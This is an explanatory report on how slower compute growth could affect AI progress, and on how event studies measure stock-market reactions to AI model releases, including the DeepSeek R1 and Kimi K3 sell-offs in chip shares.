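How far progress would slow depends on whether better methods would keep arriving without more compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that they would not. In their model the time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency improves according to

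dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments, and λ sets how much additional experiments help. A positive β means that each further percentage gain in efficiency is harder to find than the last, so E has to keep growing for efficiency to grow at a constant rate. If experiments and final runs take constant shares of a developer's compute, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

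The researchers tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Within each family, the methods are nearly the same and only compute varies. Time horizon rose roughly linearly with compute on logarithmic scales, with a similar slope for both families and some levelling off at the top. This supports the link between training compute and ability, but doesn't test the more contentious link between experiments and better methods.

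Whitfill and colleagues then applied OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows after about 2028. In their projection, models reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because models reach that milestone later and more of the progress toward it happens after compute growth slows.

The forecast's dates are outdated because it used a doubling time of about seven months, and METR now reports 3.6 months. At that rate, starting from 27 hours in November 2026, public models would reach a working month (about 167 hours) in the autumn of 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The proportional rule may still hold for later milestones.

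If training runs stopped getting longer, compute growth would fall from fivefold to 3.6-fold a year. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, progress would then slow by a fifth, and METR's doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to 4.5. If efficiency instead grew tenfold a year regardless of compute, progress would slow by only 8%, for a doubling time of 3.9 months. If compute stopped growing altogether, progress would eventually stop under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, but with independent efficiency growth it would continue at 59% of its earlier speed, with a doubling time of about six months.

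Gundlach and colleagues' results also favour the gloomier assumption, because an improvement that matters only at scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment. A developer short of compute might therefore never notice it. Better data could weaken the link between compute and progress, since a company can pay experts or build new practice environments without many more chips. Slower compute growth may also take time to affect progress. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) expected compute growth to slow by around 2029 and AI progress perhaps two or three years after that.

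Whitfill and colleagues deliberately exclude the possibility that AI systems take over the research and find better methods without a matching increase in experiments. Ho suspects that a shortage of compute would hold such systems back, but he still gives about a 15% chance that automated research would raise efficiency 100,000-fold in a single year.

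## How the price effect of an announcement is isolated

Economists use an event study to separate the effect of a model release from everything else that moves a share price that day. The study compares the share's actual return with an estimate of what the return would have been without the news. This method works best when news arrives suddenly and on its own, but AI news rarely arrives that way.

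### Subtracting the expected return

The researcher first fixes the date on which investors could have learned the news. The next step is to take the share's daily returns from an earlier period, called the estimation window, and fit a straight line that relates them to the market's returns:

expected return = a + b × market return

Here b is the share's market beta, the percentage the share typically moves when the market moves 1%, and a is the share's average return on days when the market is flat. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over the event window, the days around the event.

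Suppose Halden, the hypothetical AI developer, buys its chips from a listed supplier whose shares have a beta of 1.8 and an alpha of zero. On the day Halden releases a model, the market falls 1% and the supplier's shares fall 6%. The market's fall accounts for 1.8 percentage points of that drop, which leaves an abnormal return of −4.2%.

| Day | Market | Share | Expected return | Abnormal return |
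|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | +0.5% | +1.4% | +0.9% | +0.5% |
| Release | −1.0% | −6.0% | −1.8% | −4.2% |
| After the release | +1.0% | +2.5% | +1.8% | +0.7% |
| Total | | | | −3.0% |

The last step is to estimate how often chance alone would produce such a result. If the share's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2% on ordinary days and follow a normal distribution, a move of at least 4.2% in either direction happens about one day in 28. Over three days random moves accumulate, and the standard deviation grows to 3.5% (2% × √3), so chance could easily produce a total of −3.0%. The release therefore looks significant over one day but not over three, so researchers should choose the window before they see the results.

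The estimated effect also depends on the model of expected returns. Chen's NYU Shanghai thesis, *Impact of AI Adoption Announcements on Stock Returns in the Chinese Market* (2026), covers 104 announcements by Chinese companies that they were adopting or developing AI. The estimation window ran from 200 to five trading days before each announcement. With the market as the only benchmark, the average cumulative abnormal return was 5.6% from the announcement to five days later, and 4.1% to 20 days later. When Chen also adjusted for company size and for how cheap the shares were, the 20-day average fell to 2.3% and was no longer statistically significant. The five-day average remained significant, but the median was below 1% with either benchmark.

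### Kinds of AI news

An average over many announcements is hard to interpret if they tell investors different things.

| Kind of news | What investors learn | Difficulty in dating it |
|---|---|---|
| Model release | A new model exists and customers can use it | Testers and journalists may know earlier |
| Benchmark result | How the model compares with others | Outside results may come days after the release |
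| Research result | What a method can do, perhaps before any product uses it | Specialists may read it long before most investors |
| Product launch | Who can use a model, for what and at what price | The model may already be public |
| Chip order | How much a buyer plans to spend and which supplier gains | Reports of talks may precede the contract |

A chip order gives direct information about a supplier's revenue but little about what AI can do. A research result that makes training cheaper is news about technology, and it could lower the same supplier's expected sales. Averaging the price effects of both kinds of announcement could give a result close to zero even if each moved the supplier's share price.

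An announcement can also combine several kinds of news. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents two models, their abilities and their prices. OpenAI reported that Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). If a competitor's shares had fallen that day, an event study could not have shown whether investors were worried about Astra's ability or its price.

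Researchers therefore have to be selective about which announcements they study. Chen used a language model to sort the announcements, checked its labels against a second model's and settled disagreements by hand. This removed vague statements about AI and announcements about computing infrastructure with no stated use. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, kept only major releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which gave them 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025. They preferred releases to events such as earnings reports because releases are less directly linked to a company's finances.

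### Early leaks and late reactions

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, points out that a betting market on the release date had begun to move on 3 August, and that information about the size of the improvement had been emerging gradually for months. The betting market shows only that the date leaked, but some outsiders learn how good a model is before its release. Andrews and Farboodi note that METR received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days early, and that the US and British AI safety institutes tested o1 before its public release.

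If investors have already traded on a leak, the return on release day reflects only the information that was still unknown. A researcher who measures returns only from that day onward will underestimate the announcement's effect.

Investors can also react late. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but the fall in Nvidia's shares that commentators blamed on it came on 27 January. A window of one day either side of the release would have missed the fall. A longer window would have included it, along with the effects of any other news from that week.

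Andrews and Farboodi allow for both problems with windows that run from 30 trading days before a release to 30 after it, and they also report results for 15 days either side. Longer windows are noisier. For the chip supplier above, the standard deviation of the cumulative abnormal return would be about 11% over 31 days and 16% over 61. Small errors in the expected return also add up. If the share had been rising 0.3% a day during the estimation window, the formula would predict a gain of 18% over 61 days even in a flat market. If the share then simply stopped rising, the release would appear to have lowered its price.

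### Overlapping windows

Sixteen of the 30 release dates fall in 2025. With 61-day windows, the average trading day in the full sample falls in more than two windows. On 18 November 2025, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, one trading day after xAI's Grok 4.1 and four after OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Simple averaging would count that day's full price change toward all three releases.

Björkegren and, in a later version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi use a regression that splits it. Each day's change is the sum of the effects of every release whose window includes that day, plus an error. For 18 November, leaving out releases further away, this gives

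change = α₀ + α₁ + α₄ + error

where α₀ is the effect on the day of a release, α₁ the effect one trading day later and α₄ the effect four days later. The regression finds the values of α that best fit all the days together, and adding them up gives the cumulative effect. This works if effects simply add and every release has the same effect at the same delay. It is hard to believe that investors responded identically to Grok 4.1 and GPT-5.1, and Andrews and Farboodi accept that the solution is imperfect. They think it is still better than ignoring the overlap.

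Major releases also fall within the estimation window. No 200-day stretch of 2025 was free of them, so a share's "normal" behaviour that year already includes its reactions to AI news.

### A benchmark that contains the share

An event study uses the market's return to estimate how a company's shares would have moved without the news. This fails when the company is large enough to move the market. Der Stieg (2026) calculates in the markets newsletter *Beneath the Index* that Nvidia contributed 83 points of the S&P 500's 387-point gain in the week of 23 November 2026, when Nvidia's shares rose 19.9%. That implies that Nvidia made up about 6% of the index.

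Most of the market reaction came on the Monday, when Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, 11 days after he resigned. Nvidia's shares rose 31.5%, according to Xinhua's *Huang's Nvidia return lifts markets, raises governance concerns* (2026), and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher* (2026) reports a 4.73% gain in the S&P 500. At a weight of 6%, Nvidia accounted for about 1.9 percentage points of the index's gain, and the rest of the index rose about 3.0%. With a beta of 1.8, Nvidia's abnormal return would be 23% against the full index and 26% against the index without Nvidia.

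Removing the company from the benchmark solves only part of the problem, because its news can also move other AI shares. Technology shares as a group rose 9% that day. A researcher who used this group as the benchmark to remove general enthusiasm for technology would also subtract much of the effect they wanted to measure.

### What moved Nvidia on 13 November 2026

Nvidia's shares had fallen about 2% ten days earlier, on Friday 13 November. Huang had resigned the day before over his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company under scrutiny over exports of Nvidia chips to China. The table takes Friday's closing prices from Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops Friday on Nvidia Fallout But Ends the Week Up* and the rest from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026).

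| | Thursday 12 November | Friday 13 November |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −4.3% | −2% |
| AMD | +5.9% | −8.8% |
| Broadcom | +5.5% | −4.8% |
| S&P 500 | −0.35% | −0.4% |

On Thursday investors bought Nvidia's competitors, which suggests they saw the resignation as a problem for Nvidia alone. On Friday they sold the competitors too, so the resignation can't be the whole explanation unless investors changed their minds about who would benefit.

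Several other things happened that day. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained on television that the Commerce Department had delayed export restrictions on Megaspeed (Catalini and Rugaber, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agreed to testify to the Senate about Nvidia's sales to China. HSBC downgraded Nvidia and cut its price target from $360 to $170 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close mixed as chip sell-off deepens*, 2026). New figures showed producer prices up 6.5% from a year earlier, and traders raised the odds of an interest-rate rise in December.

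The inflation figures are the least likely cause. They came out before trading began, and Kiplinger reports that stocks opened higher before technology shares pulled them down. The threat of tighter export controls is a better explanation because it would affect the whole chip industry, and an economist at Interactive Brokers gave that explanation at the time. Nvidia probably fell because of the resignation's aftermath and the export dispute, though daily prices aren't enough to determine how much each contributed. None of these accounts mentions a new AI model as a cause.

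A mid-session figure can also overstate the fall. The 4.1% loss reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia Extends Mid-Session Losses, Down 4.1%* (2026) was measured at 10:40 a.m. and had halved by the close. With a beta of 1.8, the closing figures imply an abnormal return of about −1.3%, well within ordinary daily variation for a share like the chip supplier's above.

Even the start of the event is debatable. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026), an official filing dates Huang's departure to 11 November, a day before Nvidia named an interim replacement. Investors had started selling when the revelations appeared, so less than half of the week's 12.75% fall came on Thursday and Friday.

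OpenAI released GPT-6.2 two trading days after that Friday. Nvidia was due to report its quarterly results on the evening of the release, and Huang returned four trading days later. A study that uses a 15-day window around the release would therefore include the resignation, the results and the 31.5% jump. The jump alone would add about one percentage point to an average over 30 releases.

Chen dealt with such cases by dropping every announcement within seven days of the company's financial report. Applying that rule to AI releases and Nvidia's financial reports would remove GPT-6.2, but dropping every release near important news would leave few to study. Andrews and Farboodi instead control for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news in their regression. They also repeat the analysis, leaving out each possible set of one, two or three dates in turn. One date that could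 distort the results is 14 March 2023, when GPT-4 and the first Claude came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

### Random dates as a test

Standard statistical tests can overstate certainty with so few events. Björkegren drew random dates, on which no effect should appear, and found that 95% confidence intervals for bond yields included zero only about 91–92% of the time.

A permutation test avoids this by comparing the effect around the real release dates with the effect around random dates, called placebo dates. Andrews and Farboodi replace the release dates with randomly chosen trading days, keeping the same number in each year, and recalculate the effect. They do this 5,000 times. If only 100 of the 5,000 placebo results (2%) are lower than the real one, the p-value is about 4%, because the share is doubled to allow for equally extreme results in the other direction.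 The placebo dates also account for trends. Nvidia's shares rose so much after 2022 that they gained around most dates, so a gain around releases is weak evidence of an effect unless it is larger than usual.

The test assumes that releases are equally likely on any day of the year. But developers may rush to answer a rival's release, which clusters the dates, or avoid days with other big news. To account for clustering, Andrews and Farboodi keep the real dates and shift the price series forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. They have to leave out the last eight dates because too little price data follows them. To account for developers avoiding big news, they draw placebo dates from days with scheduled news, such as central bank meetings, inflation reports and technology conferences.

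None of these tests can make up for the small number of releases. If a share has a daily standard deviation of 2%, a researcher with 30 independent releases would have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 1.0% in a one-day window. The effect would have to be 5.7% in a 31-day window and 8.0% in a 61-day window. Overlap between windows makes the real thresholds higher. Detecting an average effect of 1% over 31 days would take almost 1,000 releases, so a statistically insignificant result from 30 doesn't rule out effects that investors would consider large.

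An average can also hide effects that cancel out, since some releases impress investors and others disappoint them. Andrews and Farboodi separate the two using forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting website. For 17 of their dates, forecasters moved their estimate of when general AI would arrive to an earlier time, and for 13 they moved it later. Smaller groups give noisier results, so with 17 releases, the smallest effect on the share that a researcher could reliably detect over 31 days rises from 5.7% to 7.6%.

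## Why chip shares can rise or fall on news of better models

A single model release can be both good and bad news for Nvidia's shareholders. A more capable model can do more of the jobs customers will pay for, so they use it more and its owner needs more chips. But if the developer has also found a cheaper way to train or run the model, each job needs fewer chips. Which effect is larger depends on how much more customers use the model when its price falls.

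### How a lower cost per task changes spending

Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, ε. If ε is constant, cutting the cost of a task by a factor of k multiplies the number of tasks customers buy by k^ε. Each task costs 1/k as much as before, so total spending changes by a factor of

k^ε ÷ k = k^(ε−1)

The table shows what happens when the cost per task falls tenfold.

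| Elasticity | Tasks bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.3 times as many | −37% |
| 1.0 | 10 times as many | No change |
| 1.2 | 15.8 times as many | +58% |

If chips are the only cost and their price stays the same, chip sales change by the percentages in the last column. A small difference in elasticity therefore determines whether the same invention is very good or very bad for a chip maker. Investors have little evidence for estimating that elasticity, because cheaper AI might take on many tasks that nobody yet pays for AI to do.

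If a more capable model makes customers want m times as many tasks at any given price, and the cost per task falls by a factor of k, chip spending is multiplied by m × k^(ε−1), where ε is the price elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 0.8 and a tenfold fall in cost, m needs to be only about 1.6 to keep chip spending unchanged.

### Jevons and the price of coal

People who expect efficiency to increase chip sales usually cite the economist William Stanley Jevons. In *The Coal Question* (1865), he argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would make Britain burn more coal, because people would find more uses for cheaper power and iron. Between 1830 and 1863, Scottish ironmakers cut the coal they needed per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, but their total coal consumption rose tenfold. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company profits from chip sales, applies the same logic to AI.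 The headline of International Business Times' *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model* (2026) sums up his view as "Free AI Means More Chip Demand".

If efficiency alone had caused the increase in Scotland, the formula would imply an elasticity of about 3.1. But Britain also built most of its railways in this period, which would have raised demand for iron in any case, and the figures don't distinguish between the two causes.

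The argument also assumes that the resource makes up most of the price. Suppose chips account for half of what customers pay for an AI task, and salaries, profit and other costs account for the rest. A tenfold saving on chips lowers the price by only 45%. With an elasticity of 1.2, customers buy about twice as many tasks, each needing a tenth of the chips, and chip sales fall by 80%. The elasticity would have to be almost 3.9 to keep chip sales steady.

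For Nvidia's shareholders to benefit, the extra spending must also go to Nvidia rather than to another chip maker, and it must come soon enough. A developer can cancel an order as soon as it needs fewer chips, but its customers may take years to find new uses for cheaper AI.

### The DeepSeek sell-off

DeepSeek released V3, the base model for R1, in late December 2024, along with an estimate that its final training run cost $5.6 million. Chip shares did not sell off at the time.

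R1 followed on 20 January 2025, a public holiday in the United States. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific reasoning, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, about a 27th of OpenAI's prices for o1-preview. Anyone could download the weights and run the model on rented chips, which limited what any seller could charge for it.

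Over the following weekend DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost about $589 billion in value, which *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as the largest one-day loss in stock market history. An index of US-listed chip companies fell 9.1%.

The S&P 500 lost 1.5% that day. With the beta of 1.8 used earlier for a hypothetical chip supplier, the market's decline accounts for only 2.7 percentage points of Nvidia's fall, leaving an abnormal return of about −14%. Even if Nvidia's ordinary daily moves had a standard deviation of 3%, the abnormal return would be more than four standard deviations.

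The losses varied with a company's place in the supply chain. Meta, which buys huge numbers of chips but doesn't sell cloud computing, rose 1.9%. Amazon, which both buys chips on that scale and sells cloud computing, gained 0.2%, while Microsoft lost 2.1% and Alphabet 4.2%. A belief that AI would need less hardware would explain this pattern better than a general loss of faith in AI.

On Tuesday Nvidia regained around 8%, according to Morningstar's *DeepSeek revelation hits US chip stocks, ASX data centres and uranium*, which left it about a tenth below Friday's close. A year later, The Washington Post's *Nvidia’s rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later* reported that the shares were 58% higher than after the sell-off. If that figure is measured from Monday's close, they were about 31% above their price before the fall.

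### Correct, late or mistaken

Some investors thought the fall made sense. Vey-Sern Ling of the bank Union Bancaire Privée told Fortune (2025) that DeepSeek could "potentially derail the investment case for the entire AI supply chain", because that case depended on a few companies continuing to spend heavily. In a note, the bank Mizuho put DeepSeek's training and inference costs at a hundredth of those of a recent OpenAI model and a tenth of those of Meta's Llama 3 (Fortune, 2025).

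Under the elasticity formula, a small change in investors' beliefs could explain the fall in Nvidia's share price. Suppose Nvidia's value is proportional to future chip spending, and investors believed that the cost per task had permanently fallen tenfold. An elasticity of 1 would then justify no fall in the share price, while an elasticity of 0.92 would justify a fall of 17%. A 79% chance of an elasticity of 0.8 and a 21% chance of one of 1.2 would justify the same fall. Nobody in January 2025 had good enough data to rule out either belief.

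Even if the fall was reasonable, its timing was odd, because the training cost had been public for a month and R1 had been available for a week. Taboga attributes the delay to the time it took for adoption figures and outside analyses to circulate. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) reports that machine-learning specialists noticed R1's release immediately, but mainstream attention did not peak until 27 January.

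Part of the delay may have come from investors learning something new. In December they could have dismissed V3 as a cheap copy of an ordinary chatbot. R1 showed that the same base model could support frontier-level reasoning, and outsiders needed a few days to confirm that it worked as well as DeepSeek said. An app-store ranking is much less informative, because it shows that people like a free app but gives almost no indication of how many chips the app needs. Most plausibly, many investors first paid attention on the weekend of 25 January and then reacted to several weeks of news at once.

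Others called the sell-off a mistake. Chirag Dekate, a Gartner analyst who had read DeepSeek's paper, described it to SiliconANGLE (2025) as a "momentous overreaction". A year later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called it a "massive overreaction", according to The Washington Post. The cost figure is the best argument for this view, because investors who mistook the cost of one training run for the cost of a whole research programme would have greatly overestimated k.

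The later rise in Nvidia's shares is weaker evidence because it also reflects news that nobody had in January 2025, when a bet against the shares could still have been reasonable. According to a Wall Street Journal story summarised by InternetUA (2026), US technology shares recovered after OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced investments worth many billions of dollars.

### What happened to chip demand

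Taboga reports that Nvidia's revenue was $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion in the same period of 2026. Use of AI grew much faster, at least on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests from software developers to many models. Its traffic rose from 0.53 trillion tokens a week when R1 came out to 7.5 trillion a year later and 58 trillion in July 2026. The market share of closed models from the four leading US developers fell from 64% to 23%, but their traffic still grew almost fortyfold.

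The specific fear behind the sell-off, that companies would soon spend less on chips, turned out to be wrong. Taboga calls this "Jevons paradox in practice". The evidence doesn't establish that explanation, because models also became more capable over the same period, and reasoning models and agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do.

Nvidia's revenue grew 1.86-fold. If the cost per task fell tenfold and nothing else changed, that growth implies an elasticity of about 1.27, which means greater efficiency increased spending on chips, as Jevons would have predicted. But if better models also tripled the number of tasks customers wanted at any given price, an elasticity of 0.8 fits almost as well. Efficiency alone would then have cut revenue to 0.63 times its earlier level, but the extra demand for better models would have raised it to 1.89 times. Revenue figures alone aren't enough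 to tell which explanation is right, and the difference matters for the next shock. If elasticity is below one, a breakthrough that makes AI cheaper but not better would still hurt chip makers.

### Event studies of chip makers

Academic studies add less than you might expect from their number. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a preliminary paper, is the most informative. It measures returns from 21 to 28 January 2025 against a benchmark that adjusts for the market, company size and how cheap a share is relative to the company's assets. AI providers and hardware suppliers had an average cumulative abnormal return of −4.6%, statistically significant at the 1% level. Suppliers that had discussed generative AI in earlier calls with investors fell further than those that hadn't.

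Zhao's average covers seven large companies, including Apple and Tesla, and every firm in two broad industries, computers and electronic equipment. Many of these firms have little to do with AI, which helps explain why the average is so much smaller than Nvidia's loss.

Zhao mainly studied companies that might use AI. Among US firms outside the supply side, shares in those that had mentioned generative AI in calls with investors in 2023 or 2024 returned 1.2% more than shares in those that hadn't. That amounts to about $200 billion across 733 companies, a third of what Nvidia lost in a day. These companies' shares continued to do better over the following month. The gain was larger among firms short of money and firms with secrets to protect, as one would expect if investors valued a cheap model that companies could run on their own machines.

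The result is harder to explain as simple panic, since investors also identified companies that stood to gain. But it comes from a single week, and the hundreds of companies studied were reacting to the same news, so they are not independent tests. Donald Trump's inauguration fell in the same week and could also have moved share prices. Zhao repeated the test with companies that had talked about tariffs or the presidential election and found no comparable effect, which makes politics a less likely explanation.

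*Silicon Disruption* (2025) also finds a significant negative reaction to R1 among US semiconductor shares, and a stronger reaction among specialised AI companies than among larger ones. Because it examines the same event, it can't show whether chip shares usually fall when AI becomes cheaper.

*Volatility Clustering in Semiconductor Stock Returns* (Adelabu, 2026) examines how much prices move rather than in which direction. It covers Nvidia, AMD and Intel from January 2015 to March 2025, and three events: the launch of ChatGPT, its upgrade in May 2024 and the release of R1. Volatility rose more after bad news, such as a new competitor, than after good news, and it spread between Nvidia and AMD in particular. Three companies and three events are too few to say much about AI releases in general, and greater volatility doesn't show whether a company has become more or less valuable.

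The evidence on ChatGPT is the weakest. In *Analyzing NVIDIA's Stock Market Reaction Following the Launch of ChatGPT*, Zhang (2025) reports that Nvidia earned an abnormal return of 11.5% in the 20 days before the event and 8.9% in the 20 days after it, though only the first is significant at the 5% level. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the price data run from 15 February to 20 March 2023. That is 23 trading days, too few to include both the 20 days before an event and the 20 days after it. Zhang also fits a line to results labelled "simulated". Because of these problems, the paper offers no usable estimate of how ChatGPT's launch affected Nvidia.

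### Kimi K3 and the fall of July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and chip shares fell again. The South China Morning Post ran an article titled *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* (Liu, 2026). An equity strategist at the bank UBS asked in a research note what would happen "if Chinese AI models become much better – and much cheaper".

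K3 was much better than earlier Chinese models but not much cheaper than its closest US competitors. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, half or slightly more than half of what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used unusually many tokens per answer. Taboga therefore compares the cost of running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests, which was $2,437 for K3, $3,443 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. xAI's Grok 4.5, a slightly weaker model, cost $640.

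If these prices reflect the computing power each model needs, k was about 1.4 for K3 compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 27 for R1 compared with o1-preview. With an elasticity of 0.8, chip spending would fall by 7% for K3 and 48% for R1. Prices are only a rough guide to costs, since a new competitor may accept a low profit margin or a loss. But by this reasoning K3 should have worried Nvidia's shareholders far less than R1 did, which is consistent with the share price changes in Taboga's data.

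| | R1: 24–27 January 2025 | K3: 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| US-listed chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |

The January figures cover one trading day and the July figures two. With the same beta as before, Nvidia's abnormal return in July was about −1.9%, which is within the range of ordinary two-day movements. Meta fell further than Nvidia, although it had gained in January. Rival Chinese developers had by far the largest losses, which suggests that investors saw K3 mainly as new competition for companies that sell models.

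It isn't clear that K3 caused the fall in chip shares. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026) reports that Nvidia closed down 2.21% on Friday 17 July, the day it says Moonshot unveiled K3. Taboga dates the release to 16 July. Nvidia had already lost about 2.4% on Thursday, which Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as chip stocks sink on AI spending concerns* (2026) attributed to weak retail sales and a report that Google had delayed its next model, Gemini 3.5 Pro. On successive days, press accounts linked falling chip shares first to a model's delay and then to another model's release. Either explanation could be right, because a delay can reduce demand for chips and a cheaper model can reduce the chips needed per task. But a theory that can explain a fall after either kind of news needs evidence beyond the fall itself.

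ABC News' *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (2026), published on the Friday, attributed the decline to higher spending plans at TSMC, fears of an interest-rate rise and investors taking profits after a long rally. It did not mention K3. A fund of the 25 largest US-listed chip companies had already lost 9.5% in a month. The chip index lost about 10% over the week, according to the Wall Street Journal story. Taboga's figures imply that more than four percentage points of this loss came by Wednesday's close, before K3's release, so the release may have deepened the sell-off but didn't start it.

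K3 also gave investors reasons to expect more demand for hardware. A model of its size needs a lot of memory, and *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) quotes a fund manager who thought memory makers were in the best position of any chip companies. Shares in SMIC, China's largest contract chip manufacturer, rose as much as 5.4% in Shanghai on the Monday. Although K3's weights are free to download, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers within days of the release because it had too few chips to serve them.

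### Google's chips

A better model's effect on Nvidia also depends on whose chips its developer uses. Google trains and runs its Gemini models on its own TPUs, so a better Gemini can increase total spending on AI chips while reducing Nvidia's share of it. Fortune (2025) put Nvidia's share of AI computing in data centers in early 2025 at more than 80%, or as much as 98% excluding the chips that cloud companies design for themselves. If that share fell from 80% to 70%, total spending would have to rise by about 14% to keep Nvidia's sales the same.

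In November 2025, a week after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, The Information reported that Meta was in talks to use Google's TPUs in its own data centers. Nvidia's shares fell about 2.6% the day after the report. They often fall that much, so the drop gives little idea of how large investors thought the threat from TPUs was.

Who buys Google's chips probably matters more to Nvidia than how well Gemini scores. Gemini 3 showed that TPUs could support frontier AI, but Google's earlier models had already suggested this. The report of Meta's interest in TPUs showed that Google might sell them to one of Nvidia's largest customers.

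### When companies announce the spending itself

A large order leaves investors with much less to estimate. The buyer states how much hardware it intends to buy, so they don't have to work out how many chips a new model needs or how customers will respond to a lower price.

Some reactions in 2025 were correspondingly large. On 10 September Oracle's shares rose about 36% after it reported $455 billion of contracted future revenue, most of it for cloud computing. On 6 October AMD rose about 24% when OpenAI agreed to buy several years' worth of its chips. Nvidia gained only about 4% on 22 September, when it announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. TMTPost's *From Nvidia to DeepSeek* reports that OpenAI was to deploy between four and five million Nvidia chips under the partnership.

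Surprise explains the difference between AMD's and Nvidia's share price gains better than the size of the orders does. Investors already expected OpenAI to buy large numbers of Nvidia chips. AMD had been a minor supplier of AI chips, and the order suggested that a leading developer thought AMD's products were good enough. Nvidia was also worth many times as much as AMD, so its 4% gain added more market value in dollars than AMD's 24% gain.

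These announcements also combine news about demand with news about how the deals are financed. Nvidia planned to fund a customer that would use the money, directly or indirectly, to buy Nvidia's chips. AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to about a tenth of its shares almost for free if the partnership met certain targets. Such terms make an order worth less to the seller than its headline value. Orders can also fall through, or cost more to fulfil than investors expect. By mid-December 2025 Oracle's shares were below their price before the September jump, as investors worried about how much it would have to borrow to build the data centers.

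By July 2026 chip shares could fall even after a company promised to spend more. TSMC beat profit forecasts on 16 July and raised its plans for capital spending, which should help the companies that sell it equipment. The next afternoon TSMC's shares were down more than 3%, and those of Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, were down 4.6%. ABC News linked the wider decline to doubts about whether AI would earn enough to justify its cost. To an investor with those doubts, a larger budget means more money may be wasted. Mark Malek of the brokerage Siebert Financial made a similar point about K3, saying that every free frontier-grade model weakens the assumption that spending on AI will pay off.

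## How announcements move AI developers and the firms AI might replace

A better model changes who does a piece of work and what it costs, so it affects many firms besides chip makers. Suppose Halden, the hypothetical developer, releases a model that translates documents as well as a listed translation agency does, at a tenth of the price. The agency's customers pay it $1 billion a year, of which $800 million covers staff and other costs and $200 million is profit. If they all switch, they save $900 million a year, Halden gains $100 million in annual revenue and the agency loses its business. A rival developer also loses value if its investors had expected it to win those customers.

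At the 8% discount rate used earlier, a completely unexpected release would cost the agency's shareholders $2.5 billion. The customers' savings would be worth more than $11 billion, but they would be spread across thousands of companies, and competition might force those companies to pass the money on to consumers. On the day of the release, the agency's share price would collapse and hardly any others would rise. Large falls in the share prices of firms whose work AI could replace are therefore poor evidence that investors expect AI to do economic harm overall.

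### Firms whose staff do work that AI can do

The best-known study of the winners is *Generative AI and Firm Values*, in which Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) used AI to rate how exposed work tasks were to the technology, then turned the ratings into scores for occupations and firms. Shares in highly exposed firms gained about 5% relative to less exposed ones after ChatGPT's launch, according to a summary of the result in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026). The gain was larger for firms with valuable data and was distinct from any effect of AI on the firms' products.

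Exposure here means that AI could do some of the work a firm now pays people to do. A 5% gain doesn't require investors to expect AI to do much of that work. If a firm's wage bill is twice its profit, a permanent saving of 2.5% on wages raises profit by 5%. But the 5% is a difference between two groups, so it doesn't show whether exposed firms gained or just lost less. It is also an average, so some exposed firms could still lose value. The translation agency's shareholders would lose everything, even though its staff would score as highly exposed.

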